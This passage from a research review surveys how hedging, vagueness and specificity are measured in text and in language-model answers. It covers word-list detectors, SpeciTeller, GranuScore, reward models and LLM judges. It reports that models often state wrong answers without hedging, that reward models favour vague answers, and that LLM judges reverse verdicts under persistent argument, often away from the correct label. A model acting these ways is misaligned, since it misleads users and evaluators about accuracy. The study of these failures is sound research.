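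The best Wikipedia system missed almost half of the uncertain sentences. Every system in that task had higher precision than recall, so each missed more uncertain sentences than it wrongly flagged. Farkas and colleagues suggest that the systems may have used only reliable patterns, or that the training data may not have covered all the patterns in the test set. Finding the exact weasel phrases was harder, with a best F-score of 36.5, compared with 81.3 for biomedical cues. The breadth of the category, which ranges from "may" to "legendary", may have contributed to the lower score.

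Scope was difficult partly because a system got credit only if it identified the exact cue and both ends of the scope, so including one stray citation counted as a complete failure. Errors also accumulated, because each system had to find the cue before it could work out the scope. BioScope's annotators disagreed over scopes in full papers, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the task itself. A program that only needs to identify roughly which claim is uncertain could do better than the score of 57.3 implies.

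### From word lists to language models

The simplest detector searches text for words on a list. Marc Light and colleagues used a handmade list in 2004 to find speculative sentences in medical abstracts. A list is easy to inspect, but it doesn't distinguish between different senses of a word. "The larva appears healthy" is a hedge, while "the larva appears late in the season" is not, and a list containing "appears" would flag both.

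Later systems learned from labelled examples. Some of the competition's entries treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words and learned which words made uncertainty more likely. Others used sequence labelling, which decides whether each word belongs to a cue by considering the words around it. Sequence labelling did best on the biomedical sentences, where context helps to separate real cues from false ones, while the unordered approach did best on Wikipedia. Farkas and colleagues suggest this may be because weasel phrases are more diverse than the fairly simple patterns of biomedical sentences.

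To judge factuality, a program has to combine markers from different parts of a sentence as well as detect them. Saurí and Pustejovsky built a program called De Facto to do this and tested it against FactBank in *Assessing the Factuality Degree of Events in Text*. More recent systems fine-tune a pretrained language model on labelled sentences, which lets them use the whole context. They can score well but still fail when readers infer the writer's view from more than the wording. For example, "My uncle thinks he knows better than his cardiologist" suggests that he doesn't, although no word in it denies that he does. Most factuality systems also predict only the author's commitment, so they would miss the difference between the cardiologists' view and the one expressed in the model's answer.

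Other work grades certainty instead of sorting sentences into "certain" and "uncertain". Pei and Jurgens, in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), measure it both for whole sentences and for separate aspects of what a sentence reports. For example, the answer "Coffee definitely lowers the risk, perhaps by 15%" expresses certainty about the direction of the effect but doubt about its size. Separate scores can record this difference, while a single score would have to average the two.

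An evaluator can now also give a language model written instructions for grading the hedging in an answer. This needs no training data, but the instructions must specify whether "likely" is a hedge and whether a plain statement counts as confident or neutral. These choices can change the results considerably, even when people do the grading.

### Hedging in model answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied whether models' unprompted hedges indicate which answers are wrong. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version with its main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led. The answer key stayed the same, so a model could answer the incomplete version correctly only by guessing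 the missing subject.

Two raters coded the wording of each answer on three levels. "Hedged" covered expressions such as "I think" and "might". "Qualified" covered "likely" and "generally", and was the default for plain statements. "Assertive" covered words such as "definitely". The researchers counted answers that only asked for clarification or declined to answer as abstentions and left them out of the error rates.

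The raters coded 75.3% of wrong answers as qualified or assertive rather than hedged, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to identify most of the errors, appearing in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with an AUROC of 0.56 (0.5 is chance), which here is how often a wrong answer has a more hedged code than a correct one, counting ties as half. The calculation is simple if we reduce the code to "hedged" and "not hedged":

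- The wrong answer is hedged and the correct one isn't: 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.22.
- Both have the same code: 0.247 × 0.111 + 0.753 × 0.889 = 0.70.
- AUROC = 0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57.

The published figure differs slightly because it uses all three levels. About 70% of the pairs are ties, so the wording usually gives no reason to trust one answer over the other.

Removing the subject of the question hardly changed how often the models hedged their wrong answers. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They mentioned the missing context or stated whom they had assumed the question was about in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete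 questions.

The figures depend on the coding rules. Because "likely" counts as qualified, some of the 75.3% contain a weak hedge, and a BioScope annotator would have marked more answers as uncertain. The raters' kappa for hedging was only 0.498 at first, and rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers. Their agreement didn't guarantee correct labels, since both raters had marked requests for clarification as incorrect answers, and the researchers had to change 247 labels after an audit.

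The study also used short factual questions and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging. Longer answers on contested subjects could contain many more hedges. Sadi and colleagues had planned to measure consistency by asking questions repeatedly but didn't, so their results can't show whether the hedged answers would have passed a consistency check more often.

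A hedged answer can certainly fail one if its claim is specific. "I think it was the Apache" rules out every other tribe, so if the model named a different tribe under another wording, a paraphrase check could catch the conflict, provided that it compared the names and didn't treat "I think" as cancelling the claim. (Whether to keep or remove a hedge before testing a claim is a separate problem.)

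### When hedge words mislead

Counting cues can make a generic answer look committed because it has no hedge, and a precise estimate look hedged because it states a probability. The table gives the labels that the guidelines would probably produce for five answers about coffee and heart disease, and a reply that would conflict with each.

| Answer | BioScope cue | FactBank certainty, according to the model | A conflicting reply |
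|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, by about 15% | None | Certain | By about 30% |
| It is 80% likely that coffee lowers the risk by 10% to 20% | "likely" | Probable | That is 50% likely |
| It may, for some people | "may" | Possible | It can't, for anyone |
| Some studies find a benefit, others do not | None | Uncommitted | No study finds a benefit |
| Coffee affects the heart in several ways | None | Certain | Coffee has no effect on the heart |

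An evaluator who discarded every answer containing a BioScope cue would throw out the 80% estimate and keep the two-sided and generic answers. Yet the estimate is much easier to test. If the model separately gave a 40% chance that the reduction would fall outside the estimated range, the two probabilities would add up to 120% and fail a negation check. The generic answer conflicts only with replies that hardly anyone would give.

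*Wrong with Confidence* codes "likely" as qualified, so it doesn't penalise the estimate. But it also codes plain statements as qualified by default, so the estimate and the generic answer get the same code. A broader list of hedges doesn't solve the problem either. Lakoff's list includes "roughly", and a detector that also flagged "about" would mark even "by about 15%" as hedged.

FactBank's labels handle the two-sided answer better, because they show that the model hasn't committed to a benefit. Even perfect labelling can't identify the generic answer, which states with certainty that coffee affects the heart in several ways, because the question asked about a different claim. Detecting the evasion requires comparing the answer with the question, or at least measuring how detailed the answer is, as specificity scores try to do. A weasel detector might flag "several ways" as a vague quantity,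 but it would find no cue in "Coffee affects the heart", which is even less informative.

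## How is the specificity of a sentence or answer measured?

Specificity is how much precise detail a text gives, regardless of the question it answers. Researchers have built programs to score it since 2011. These programs might detect vague sentences that a hedge detector misses, such as "Coffee affects the heart in several ways", which contains no hedge. Their scores agree moderately well with human ratings of news sentences and reviews, though a simple word count sometimes does as well. None of the programs takes the question as input, so they can't measure how much an answer rules out.

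### Learning from pairs of news sentences

Louis and Nenkova, who introduced the task in 2011, took their examples of general and specific sentences from *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had annotated how neighbouring sentences relate. In one of these relations, the second sentence gives further detail about something in the first. Louis and Nenkova treated the first sentence of each such pair as general and the second as specific.

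These labels are relative, and some look odd out of context. The sentence "He says he spent $300 million on his art business this year" counts as general because the next sentence describes a particular auction in New York and gives the bill and the number of works bought.

Li and Nenkova (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity*, used 2,796 of these sentences to build SpeciTeller, which scores a sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (specific). The first of its two classifiers uses surface features, such as the number of words, their average length, and the proportion of numbers, capital letters and symbols, which often indicate names and quantities. It also looks up how rare, familiar, opinionated and easy to picture the words are. The second represents the words by their meaning, using clusters of similar words and numerical vectors.

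There were too few labelled sentences to train a reliable model of vocabulary, so Li and Nenkova used co-training. Each of two classifiers labelled a large set of unlabelled news sentences and passed its most confident labels to the other as new training examples. Accuracy stopped improving after about 34,000 sentences were added. Before co-training, the first classifier was already right on 73.6% of 885 news sentences that people had labelled, compared with 54.6% for calling every sentence specific.

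SpeciTeller scores a sentence by averaging its two classifiers' probabilities that the sentence belongs to the specific class. On the tool's page at the University of Pennsylvania, a sentence about "widespread cheating" in "several states" gets 0.05, and one about altered answers at 40 schools in California gets 0.90. A score of 0.90 means that the sentence is likely to be specific by the classifiers' estimate, not that it has twice as much detail as one that scores 0.45.

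### Classroom discussions and online reviews

Specificity scores from news text don't carry over directly to other kinds of writing or speech. *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (Lugini and Litman, 2017) tested SpeciTeller on 2,057 contributions by high-school students to discussions of books and other texts. Annotators labelled a contribution low if it had none of four features, medium if it had one, and high if it had two or more. The features were a focus on one character or scene, substantial elaboration, vocabulary from the text, and a chain of reasons.

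To turn SpeciTeller's scores into these three labels, Lugini and Litman searched for the cutoffs that best matched the annotators. They labelled scores below 0.02 as low, scores above 0.78 as high, and those in between as medium. Even with these cutoffs, the weighted kappa between SpeciTeller and the annotators was 0.495, and almost half of the low-specificity contributions were labelled medium. This kappa is an upper bound because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same data. A new classifier that used SpeciTeller's features but was trained on the discussions reached a kappa of 0.576, and their best model reached 0.655.

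Retraining requires labelled examples, which most kinds of text lack. In *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2019), Ko, Durrett and Li adapted a predictor using labelled news sentences and unlabelled sentences from the new source. They trained two copies of a neural network, added different random noise to each copy's input, for instance by deleting words, and penalised the copies for giving the same sentence different scores. The total penalty to minimise was

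L = L_news + c₁ × L_disagreement + c₂ × L_distribution.

The first term is the error on labelled news, the second is the squared difference between the two copies' scores, and the third penalises the network if the mean and spread of its scores differ from those of human ratings of news. The weights are c₁ and c₂. Ko and colleagues added the third term because the copies' scores would always match if both gave every sentence the same score, just as a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes a negation check. Without this term, most scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

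They tested the method on tweets, Yelp reviews and movie reviews, which crowd workers had rated from 1 (very general) to 5 (very specific). The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and the workers' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Text | Word count | SpeciTeller | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.445 | 0.553 | 0.676 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.750 |
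| Movie reviews | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.702 |

Counting words worked better than SpeciTeller on both kinds of review. Longer sentences usually contain more detail, so part of the correlation between length and specificity is real. But relying on length is a problem when judging answers, because evasive answers can be long. The vague answer "Some studies find a benefit, others do not" has eight words, while the more specific "Yes, by about 15%" has four.

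Ko and colleagues also tried to make a chatbot less generic by filtering its training data. The data consisted of 14 million pairs of consecutive film subtitles in which the first was a question. They trained one version without the shortest replies, which made up about half of the data, and another without an equal number of the least specific replies. They adjusted both versions to give answers of the same average length. Human judges found the second version's answers more informative in 38.9% of comparisons and less informative in 29.0%, with the rest tied.

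This suggests that the specificity score captures something useful besides length. But the instructions defined "informative" as giving useful information, which Ko and colleagues distinguish from specificity. The judges did not check whether the answers narrowed down the possibilities. The bot is also several generations older than current language models.

### How GranuScore measures fineness

*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) measures granularity, which is how broadly or narrowly a text names things. The same man can be called "Tony Hawk", "a skateboarder" or "a sportsman", from finest to coarsest, so a sentence can become more precise without getting longer. Adding a fact doesn't necessarily change the granularity. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" contains more detail than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it refers to the skateboarder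 and the competition at the same level.

GranuScore runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean coarser terms. The program works as follows:

1. It splits the text into noun phrases and other meaningful terms, and drops words such as "the" and "of".
2. A language model trained on WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, places each term in a geometric space. General concepts lie near the centre and specific ones lie further out, so the distance from the centre indicates how fine a term is.
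3. The program also measures how close the term is to 999 fixed reference points, which the researchers picked at random from the titles of entries in the database Wikidata.
4. A set of decision trees turns these measurements into a raw score.
5. The program converts the raw score into a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A term with a score of 30 is finer than roughly 70% of them.
6. It averages the terms in each sentence. For a longer text, it then averages the 80% of sentences with the lowest scores.

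By this method, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. The program doesn't need a reference answer to produce these scores.

The last step makes vagueness harder to detect because it discards the coarsest fifth of a long text. If a five-sentence answer has four detailed sentences of background and one vague sentence that addresses the question, this step probably discards the vague sentence.

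The decision trees were trained on GRANOLA-EQ, a dataset of questions that each have several correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. A language model generated the coarser answers, and people checked the dataset. On questions held back for testing, GranuScore correctly ordered 89.0% of pairs of answers to the same question and 83.8% of pairs drawn from all questions. Word count ordered only 51.5% and 50.5% correctly, close to chance, so length can't explain GranuScore's success here, although most of the answers are names or short phrases. All the questions concern people, places and organisations, so the test doesn't show how well GranuScore handles quantities such as "about 15%".

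Ellinger and colleagues also compared sections of 978 scientific papers, expecting introductions to use broader terms than reviews of related work. The introduction scored higher in 68.7% of the papers. They chose the averaging method for the scores using the same papers, so this figure is slightly inflated, but several other methods gave 66% to 68%.

GranuScore and sentence length together predict human ratings of specificity better than length alone. Ellinger and colleagues fitted statistical models to the ratings of tweets and reviews that Ko and colleagues had collected, and to similar ratings of news sentences. Length alone explained between 24% (for tweets) and 52% (for Yelp reviews) of the variation in ratings. Adding GranuScore explained another 4 to 12 percentage points. Fineness is therefore part of what people mean by specificity, but length explained much more of the variation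 in this analysis.

### The granularity of model answers

Ellinger and colleagues then applied GranuScore to language models' answers. They asked five open-weight models 16,689 questions from four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and tested one of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models could answer in up to five sentences, and another language model marked each answer as correct, wrong or not attempted. The table gives the average scores, and its last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

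| Text scored | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Model's answer minus reference answer | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

The "not attempted" answers are the closest in this data to noncommittal ones. As expected, they are the coarsest, but they score only 2.9 points above correct answers on a 100-point scale. The gap may be small because a model that declines to answer often repeats names from the question ("I don't have information about where Tony Hawk was born"), which makes its reply look fine-grained. A single cutoff on the score would probably do poorly at separating declined answers from correct ones.

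The wrong answers have the most fine-grained terms, so rewarding low GranuScores would tend to favour errors, at least in this data. This may be partly because models make more mistakes on questions about finer-grained things, as the first two rows suggest. Ellinger and colleagues also think that models often match the level of detail a question implies, even when they are unsure and should give a broader answer.

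The difference between the model's answer and the reference answer is more useful, though calculating it requires a reference answer. It is about twice as large for wrong and unattempted answers as for correct ones, and it alone separates failures from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62. Ellinger and colleagues did not ask people to judge the granularity of these answers, so nobody has checked the scores of longer model answers against human judgment.

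### A test on technical documentation

*Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) examined whether the programs agree on unfamiliar text, using 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and from the documentation of GitHub, the configuration tool Ansible, and the programming language Python. SpeciTeller gave Wikipedia the highest average score (0.75, compared with 0.50 for GitHub and 0.43 for Ansible). The predictor by Ko and colleagues gave Wikipedia a lower average (0.35) than GitHub (0.40) or Ansible (0.37). The two programs' rankings of the same sentences had a correlation of 0.51 on Wikipedia, but only 0.07 on GitHub's documentation and −0.07 on Ansible's.

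Differences in sentence length explain some of the pattern in SpeciTeller's scores. The scores correlated with sentence length at 0.75 on Wikipedia and at 0.24 to 0.42 on the documentation. When D'Antonio and colleagues reweighted the sentences so that all four sources had the same mix of lengths, the gaps between Wikipedia and the documentation were still 71% to 95% of their original size.

The disagreement between the programs may have more to do with the software than with technical writing. The original 2019 version of the predictor by Ko and colleagues was not available, so D'Antonio and colleagues used later code from the same researchers. On the original tweets and reviews, this code's scores had correlations of 0.26 to 0.61 with human ratings, well below the published figures. The code was also unstable, giving average scores of 0.42, 0.07 and 0.36 in three training runs on the Python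 documentation.

SpeciTeller's scores usually changed as expected after small edits. Researchers rewrote 60 sentences by hand, adding detail to some, removing it from others and rewording the rest. The score rose for 16 of the 18 sentences with added detail and fell for 21 of the 22 with less detail. It changed by no more than 0.05 for 16 of the 20 reworded sentences. GranuScore also moved in the expected direction on average when edits were meant to change only the level of detail.

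A stricter test used rewrites by language models. For each of 60 sentences from the GitHub and Ansible documentation, D'Antonio and colleagues asked a model for three rewrites, all more specific, all less specific or all equally specific. Each program then chose one of the three. If the request was to add detail, for example, it chose the rewrite whose score had risen most. One of the researchers compared every rewrite with its original, without knowing which was which, what the request had been or how the programs had scored them. The table shows how many of the 60 chosen rewrites this reviewer judged to match the request.

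| Selection rule | Rewrites by Gemma 4 12B | Rewrites by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first rewrite | 43 (71.7%) | 31 (51.7%) |
| SpeciTeller | 50 (83.3%) | 34 (56.7%) |
| Ko and colleagues' predictor, three runs | 45 to 46 (75.0% to 76.7%) | 34 to 36 (56.7% to 60.0%) |
| GranuScore | 48 (80.0%) | 33 (55.0%) |

Every program did better than taking the first rewrite, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is SpeciTeller on Gemma's rewrites, where the gain was 11.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 21.7). Six of the seven extra successes came from requests to add detail. Even this result is tentative, because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made. They also didn't test picking the longest rewrite, which might have done just as well on the requests to add detail.

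Human ratings give a similarly mixed picture. Three people without specialist knowledge rated 40 sentences each from the GitHub and Ansible documentation. SpeciTeller's correlation with their combined ratings was 0.72 for GitHub and 0.48 for Ansible, but the researchers had chosen the sentences partly for their very high or very low SpeciTeller scores, which tends to raise such figures. GranuScore, with its direction reversed, had a correlation of 0.61 for Ansible and only 0.02 for GitHub. The raters often disagreed with each other, so no program could have matched all of them well. (Language models that rated the same sentences also gave mixed results.)

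Only two studies, then, have applied these programs to text by current language models, one to answers to factual questions and the other to single rewritten sentences. Neither study labelled answers as committed or noncommittal, so neither shows how often a specificity score would catch a noncommittal answer. D'Antonio and colleagues recommend comparing scores only within one kind of document, and only for a decision the scores have been tested on. For consistency checks, that would mean testing the scores on committed and noncommittal answers to the same questions.

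### Detail, fineness and exclusion

SpeciTeller and the predictor by Ko and colleagues are designed to measure how much detail a sentence contains, and GranuScore measures how fine-grained its terms are. A consistency check depends instead on how many possible answers to the question a reply excludes. In practice, the programs' scores also vary with length, and the measures of detail and granularity overlap to some extent because finer terms usually add detail.

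The table shows hand-assigned scores for some answers to "Does moderate coffee drinking lower the risk of heart disease?" The second column counts separate facts about coffee, the heart or the research. The last column uses the four possibilities from the earlier example: coffee lowers the risk a little, lowers it a lot, makes no difference or raises it. A reduction of 15% counts as "a little".

| Answer | Facts stated | Fineness of terms | Possibilities excluded (of 4) |
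|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, by about 15% | 2 | Fine ("15%") | 3 |
| No | 1 | No terms to judge | 2 |
| It may, for some people | 1 | Coarse ("some people") | 0 |
| Coffee affects the heart in several ways | 1 | Mixed ("coffee", "ways") | 0 |
| Some studies find a benefit, others do not | 2 | Coarse ("studies", "benefit") | 0 |
| I have no comment | 0 | Coarse ("comment") | 0 |
| Coffee contains caffeine, chlorogenic acid and cafestol | 3 | Fine ("cafestol") | 0 |

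The answer about what coffee contains excludes nothing, but a specificity score would probably rank it near the top because it has the most facts and the most fine-grained terms. Deliberate padding could raise an answer's score in the same way. The answer "No" excludes half of the possibilities, but SpeciTeller would find almost no detail in it, and GranuScore gives 100, its coarsest score, to any text without terms to judge.

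Changing the question changes only the last column. These programs are measured against ratings from crowd workers, who also judged each sentence without its context, so even the scores of a program that matched the workers perfectly would not depend on the question.

In simple positive statements, which are common, a finer term excludes more than a broader term that covers it. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" excludes everything that "Tony Hawk was born in California" excludes, and more, because San Diego is in California. Replacing the finer term with the broader one weakens the statement, so a rising GranuScore can indicate that a model has switched to a safer claim.

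Negation reverses this relationship. "Tony Hawk was not born in California" excludes more than "Tony Hawk was not born in San Diego", although "California" is less specific. The same happens with claims about all members of a group: "Coffee lowers the risk for all adults" commits the speaker to more than "Coffee lowers the risk for all retired nurses". A program that scores only the terms would rate the stronger claim as vaguer in both cases.

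## Do language-model judges and reward models penalise vagueness?

Unlike a specificity program, a language model can process both the question and the answer, so it could in principle detect that an answer avoids the question. Evaluators already use language models as judges. Developers also train *reward models*, which give each response a numerical score, to stand in for human preferences when training other models. In a direct test, reward models scored the vaguer of two answers higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from people's more often than they matched.

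### Making an answer vaguer and little else

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran that test on five features that might mislead these models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They define a vague response as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Their example of a vague answer about the benefits of exercise is that it helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. Their specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The test therefore covers generic answers, but not hedges or refusals to comment.

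Vague and specific responses usually differ in other ways too, such as length. To limit this, the researchers made their pairs by rewriting:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o answers a query as helpfully as it can.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to be more general, mentioning a wider range of topics without much detail. This is the vague version.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the vague version to be more precise, going deeper into the most relevant topic at about the same length. This is the specific version.

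The models compare the versions from steps 2 and 3. Both are rewrites, so any habits that GPT-4o adds when rewriting should affect both.

The method doesn't hold everything else constant. In the published example, the vague version is a bulleted list of eight topics with headings, while the specific version is continuous prose. In pairs testing list formatting, models favoured the more structured response 89.5% of the time. Some of their apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for lists.

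The test used 100 scientific queries, because scientific questions call for detailed answers. People had written 78 of them, all about language processing, and a language model generated 22 similar ones. Crowd workers judged the pairs for the other four features, but the vagueness pairs required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged them and took a majority vote. They report a weighted agreement of 85.7% on 98 pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits. This means 56 votes were unanimous and 42 were two to one, so even specialists who knew the purpose of the study often disagreed about which version was better.

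Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the vague version.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. (Calibration more often means that a forecaster's confidence matches its accuracy.)

A model can match the human majority's skew and still disagree with it on many pairs. For example, each might prefer the vague version in 30 of 100 pairs, with no pair in common. They would then disagree on 60 pairs, so miscalibration would be 60%.

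For vagueness, the four reward models had a skew of about 61% and a miscalibration above 50%. Choosing at random would give an expected miscalibration of 50%, so the models predicted which version people would prefer no better than chance. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features and was highest for vagueness and jargon. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick the better response directly. Vagueness was again among the features on which the models differed most from people.

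### Retraining on vague counterexamples

Further training can at least partly correct the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither response was vague, and used GPT-4o to make the rejected response vaguer. They then trained the reward models on 1,000 of these new pairs, with the original preferred response still marked as better.

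After retraining, the reward models' skew towards vague responses fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2) and their miscalibration fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. They still disagreed with the human majority on more than a quarter of the vagueness pairs.

The improvement might not carry over fully to vague answers from other sources. GPT-4o wrote the vague responses for both training and testing, under similar instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise its style of vagueness. A test on vague answers written by people or other models would show how much the reward models learned about vagueness in general.

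### Are vague statements penalised less because they are harder to falsify?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may be penalised less in the training data because they are harder to prove false. The weakening argument partly supports this, since a weaker version of a true statement must also be true. An annotator who marks down errors should therefore find fewer of them in "exercise supports health" than in a claim about visceral fat. But the vague responses in their study also make more claims, and each additional claim could be wrong.

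The data don't test the suggestion. The researchers labelled 2,500 training pairs for vagueness and measured its association with human preference, but they didn't record which statements were false or whether annotators noticed the errors. A direct test would plant errors in specific and vague responses and compare how often annotators reject each kind. The association also has other possible explanations, since a response that touches on many topics can look comprehensive and is easy to format as a list.

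### Seven models and one counting rule

An evaluator can ask a language model to rate vagueness or specificity directly, instead of asking it which answer is better. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested whether different models give the same ratings. They gave identical prompts to seven models, each from a different developer, and had them score company managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls from 2024 on 13 measures.

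Specificity appeared in two forms. In one, the model gave an overall score from 0 to 1. In the other, it applied a rule:

specificity ratio = number of specific items / total number of words.

Specific items are names of people, organisations and places, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and durations. The models agreed less on the ratio than on any other measure, even though an explicit rule should leave less room for interpretation. The table shows five of the 13 measures. The second column is the average rank correlation between pairs of models, and the third is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts.

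| Measure | Agreement between models | Variation due to the text | Reliability of ranking, seven models averaged | Reliability of score levels, seven models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74.0% | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 20.9% | 0.896 | 0.648 |
| Specificity, overall score | 0.54 | 42.4% | 0.875 | 0.838 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 25.5% | 0.797 | 0.706 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 3.9% | 0.492 | 0.219 |

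Only 3.9% of the variation in the specificity ratio came from the texts. Another 68.3% came from some models giving higher ratios overall than others, and the remaining 27.9% from models differing in their responses to particular texts.

The models failed at both parts of the calculation, counting specific items and counting words. The median number of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Their reported or implied word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice that figure. According to its output, DeepSeek's model estimated the word count by dividing the character count by 4.5. If two models found 40 specific items in a text of 3,900 words, but one used a length of 390 words and the other 7,800, their ratios would be 0.103 and 0.005. Replacing the models' totals with the true word count raised the average correlation from 0.23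 to 0.47.

Averaging several models helps with the overall specificity score. The reliability of a ranking based on k models is

G = V_text / (V_text + V_residual / k),

where V_text is the variation due to the text and V_residual is the variation from models reacting differently to particular texts. For overall specificity, this gives 42.4 / (42.4 + 42.6) = 0.50 with one model, about 0.75 with three and 0.875 with seven. Score levels are less reliable than rankings because some models score everything higher than others do. An evaluator can therefore use an average of several models to say which of two answers is more specific, but should be more careful about rejecting every answer below a fixed score.

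The models' reported confidence doesn't show which scores are trustworthy. The models reported a confidence of exactly 0.80 for about 30% of all scores. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the cases where both models in a pair were each at or above their own median confidence, the average correlation over all measures fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they measure the right thing. The seven models' average score for management clarity correlated at only 0.13 with an established measure based on a glossary of evasive phrases. The low correlation shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which is better, because the glossary isn't a gold standard either.

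### Is a "hedged" verdict stable?

A judge could disagree with other judges and still be consistent with itself. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta examined self-consistency by giving nine models several judging tasks, including deciding whether a response to a political prompt is hedged. The prompts had forms such as "Explain why some believe that {stance}", where some hedging is reasonable. The rubric counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging. One version of the task asks for the label "hedged" or "not hedged", and the other asks for a score from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (extreme hedging).

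Verdicts on hedging rarely changed (0% to 0.7% of the time, depending on the test and the scale) when the researchers repeated the same request ten times, added random characters to the instructions or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. By comparison, verdicts on whether a response was safe changed in 9.0% of identical repetitions on one dataset.

*Jagged Judges* did not reword the rubric, because a paraphrase can subtly change its criteria, so the paper can't show whether verdicts on hedging would change with different wording. An evaluator who changes the wording between experiments should compare the old and new versions on the same answers.

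Challenging the judges had a much larger effect. The researchers argued for the opposite verdict over as many as ten turns, and the table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts. On the five-point scale, a change means a move of at least two points.

| Challenge | Changed, two labels (%) | Changed, five-point scale (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the judge is sure | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Gives a counterargument | 30.1 | 11.3 |
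| Attributes the counterargument to an expert | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| Claims that three reviewers all disagree | 54.0 | 31.6 |
| Rotates through the approaches above | 48.4 | 30.6 |
| Adapts its arguments to the judge's replies | 64.0 | 71.9 |

Three language models took turns at the adaptive challenge, and the last row counts a change if any of them succeeded.

With two labels, 87.5% of the changes were towards "hedged", but on the five-point scale 27.8% were towards more hedging. The researchers think the scales may contribute to this difference, since a score can change gradually while a label can only switch to the other one. Each challenge is also an argument against the first verdict, so the direction of change depends on how many answers were first placed on each side.

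This dataset has no correct labels for hedging, so some changes may have been improvements. But on five datasets from other tasks that do have correct labels, 56% to 63% of changes under scripted challenges moved away from the right answer, and 70% did under adaptive ones. The items were mostly borderline cases, which probably raised the rates of change. Most evaluations ask a judge only once, so they avoid this problem unless someone adds a follow-up such as "Are you sure?"

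### Choosing a prompt and checking it

A judge can quote each specific item it finds, but a short program should count the quotations and divide by the actual number of words. The quotations also let a person see whether two models disagree about what counts as specific.

Graded descriptions are clearer than a choice between two labels. Under the two-label prompt in *Jagged Judges*, a response is "hedged" if caveats qualify its position and "not hedged" if it has no *significant* caveats. A response with one small caveat could fit either label, but it scores 2 on the five-point scale. Scores on that scale also changed less often under most of the scripted challenges, partly because one-point moves didn't count as changes.

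Neither prompt is suited to finding generic answers, because an answer can be generic without hedging. The five-point version also tells the judge to ignore the conversation before the response. A more suitable prompt would list the possible answers to the question and ask which ones the response rules out. None of the three studies tested such a prompt, so its reliability is unknown.

Before relying on any of these ratings, an evaluator should test the judge on pairs of answers that differ in vagueness but match in length and layout. People who haven't been told which answer is vaguer should label the pairs, and the evaluator should report how often the labellers disagree. Checking the results with a second model from another developer takes little extra effort, and Boustanifar and Mansouri recommend doing so routinely.

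Disagreement among judges can also show which ratings need human review. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine judges' first verdicts was the best predictor of which verdicts would later change, with an average correlation of magnitude 0.59 across all tasks. The correlation was weaker for two-label hedging verdicts, at 0.39 to 0.46, so a large majority doesn't guarantee a stable rating.

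### Do newer judges do better?

Newer models are better at counting. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two developers' specificity ratios rose from 0.37 to 0.61, and both models' results moved closer to those of a conventional program that applies the same counting rule. The models still undercounted total words by up to half. Agreement on management clarity, which requires more judgment, rose only from 0.68 to 0.73.

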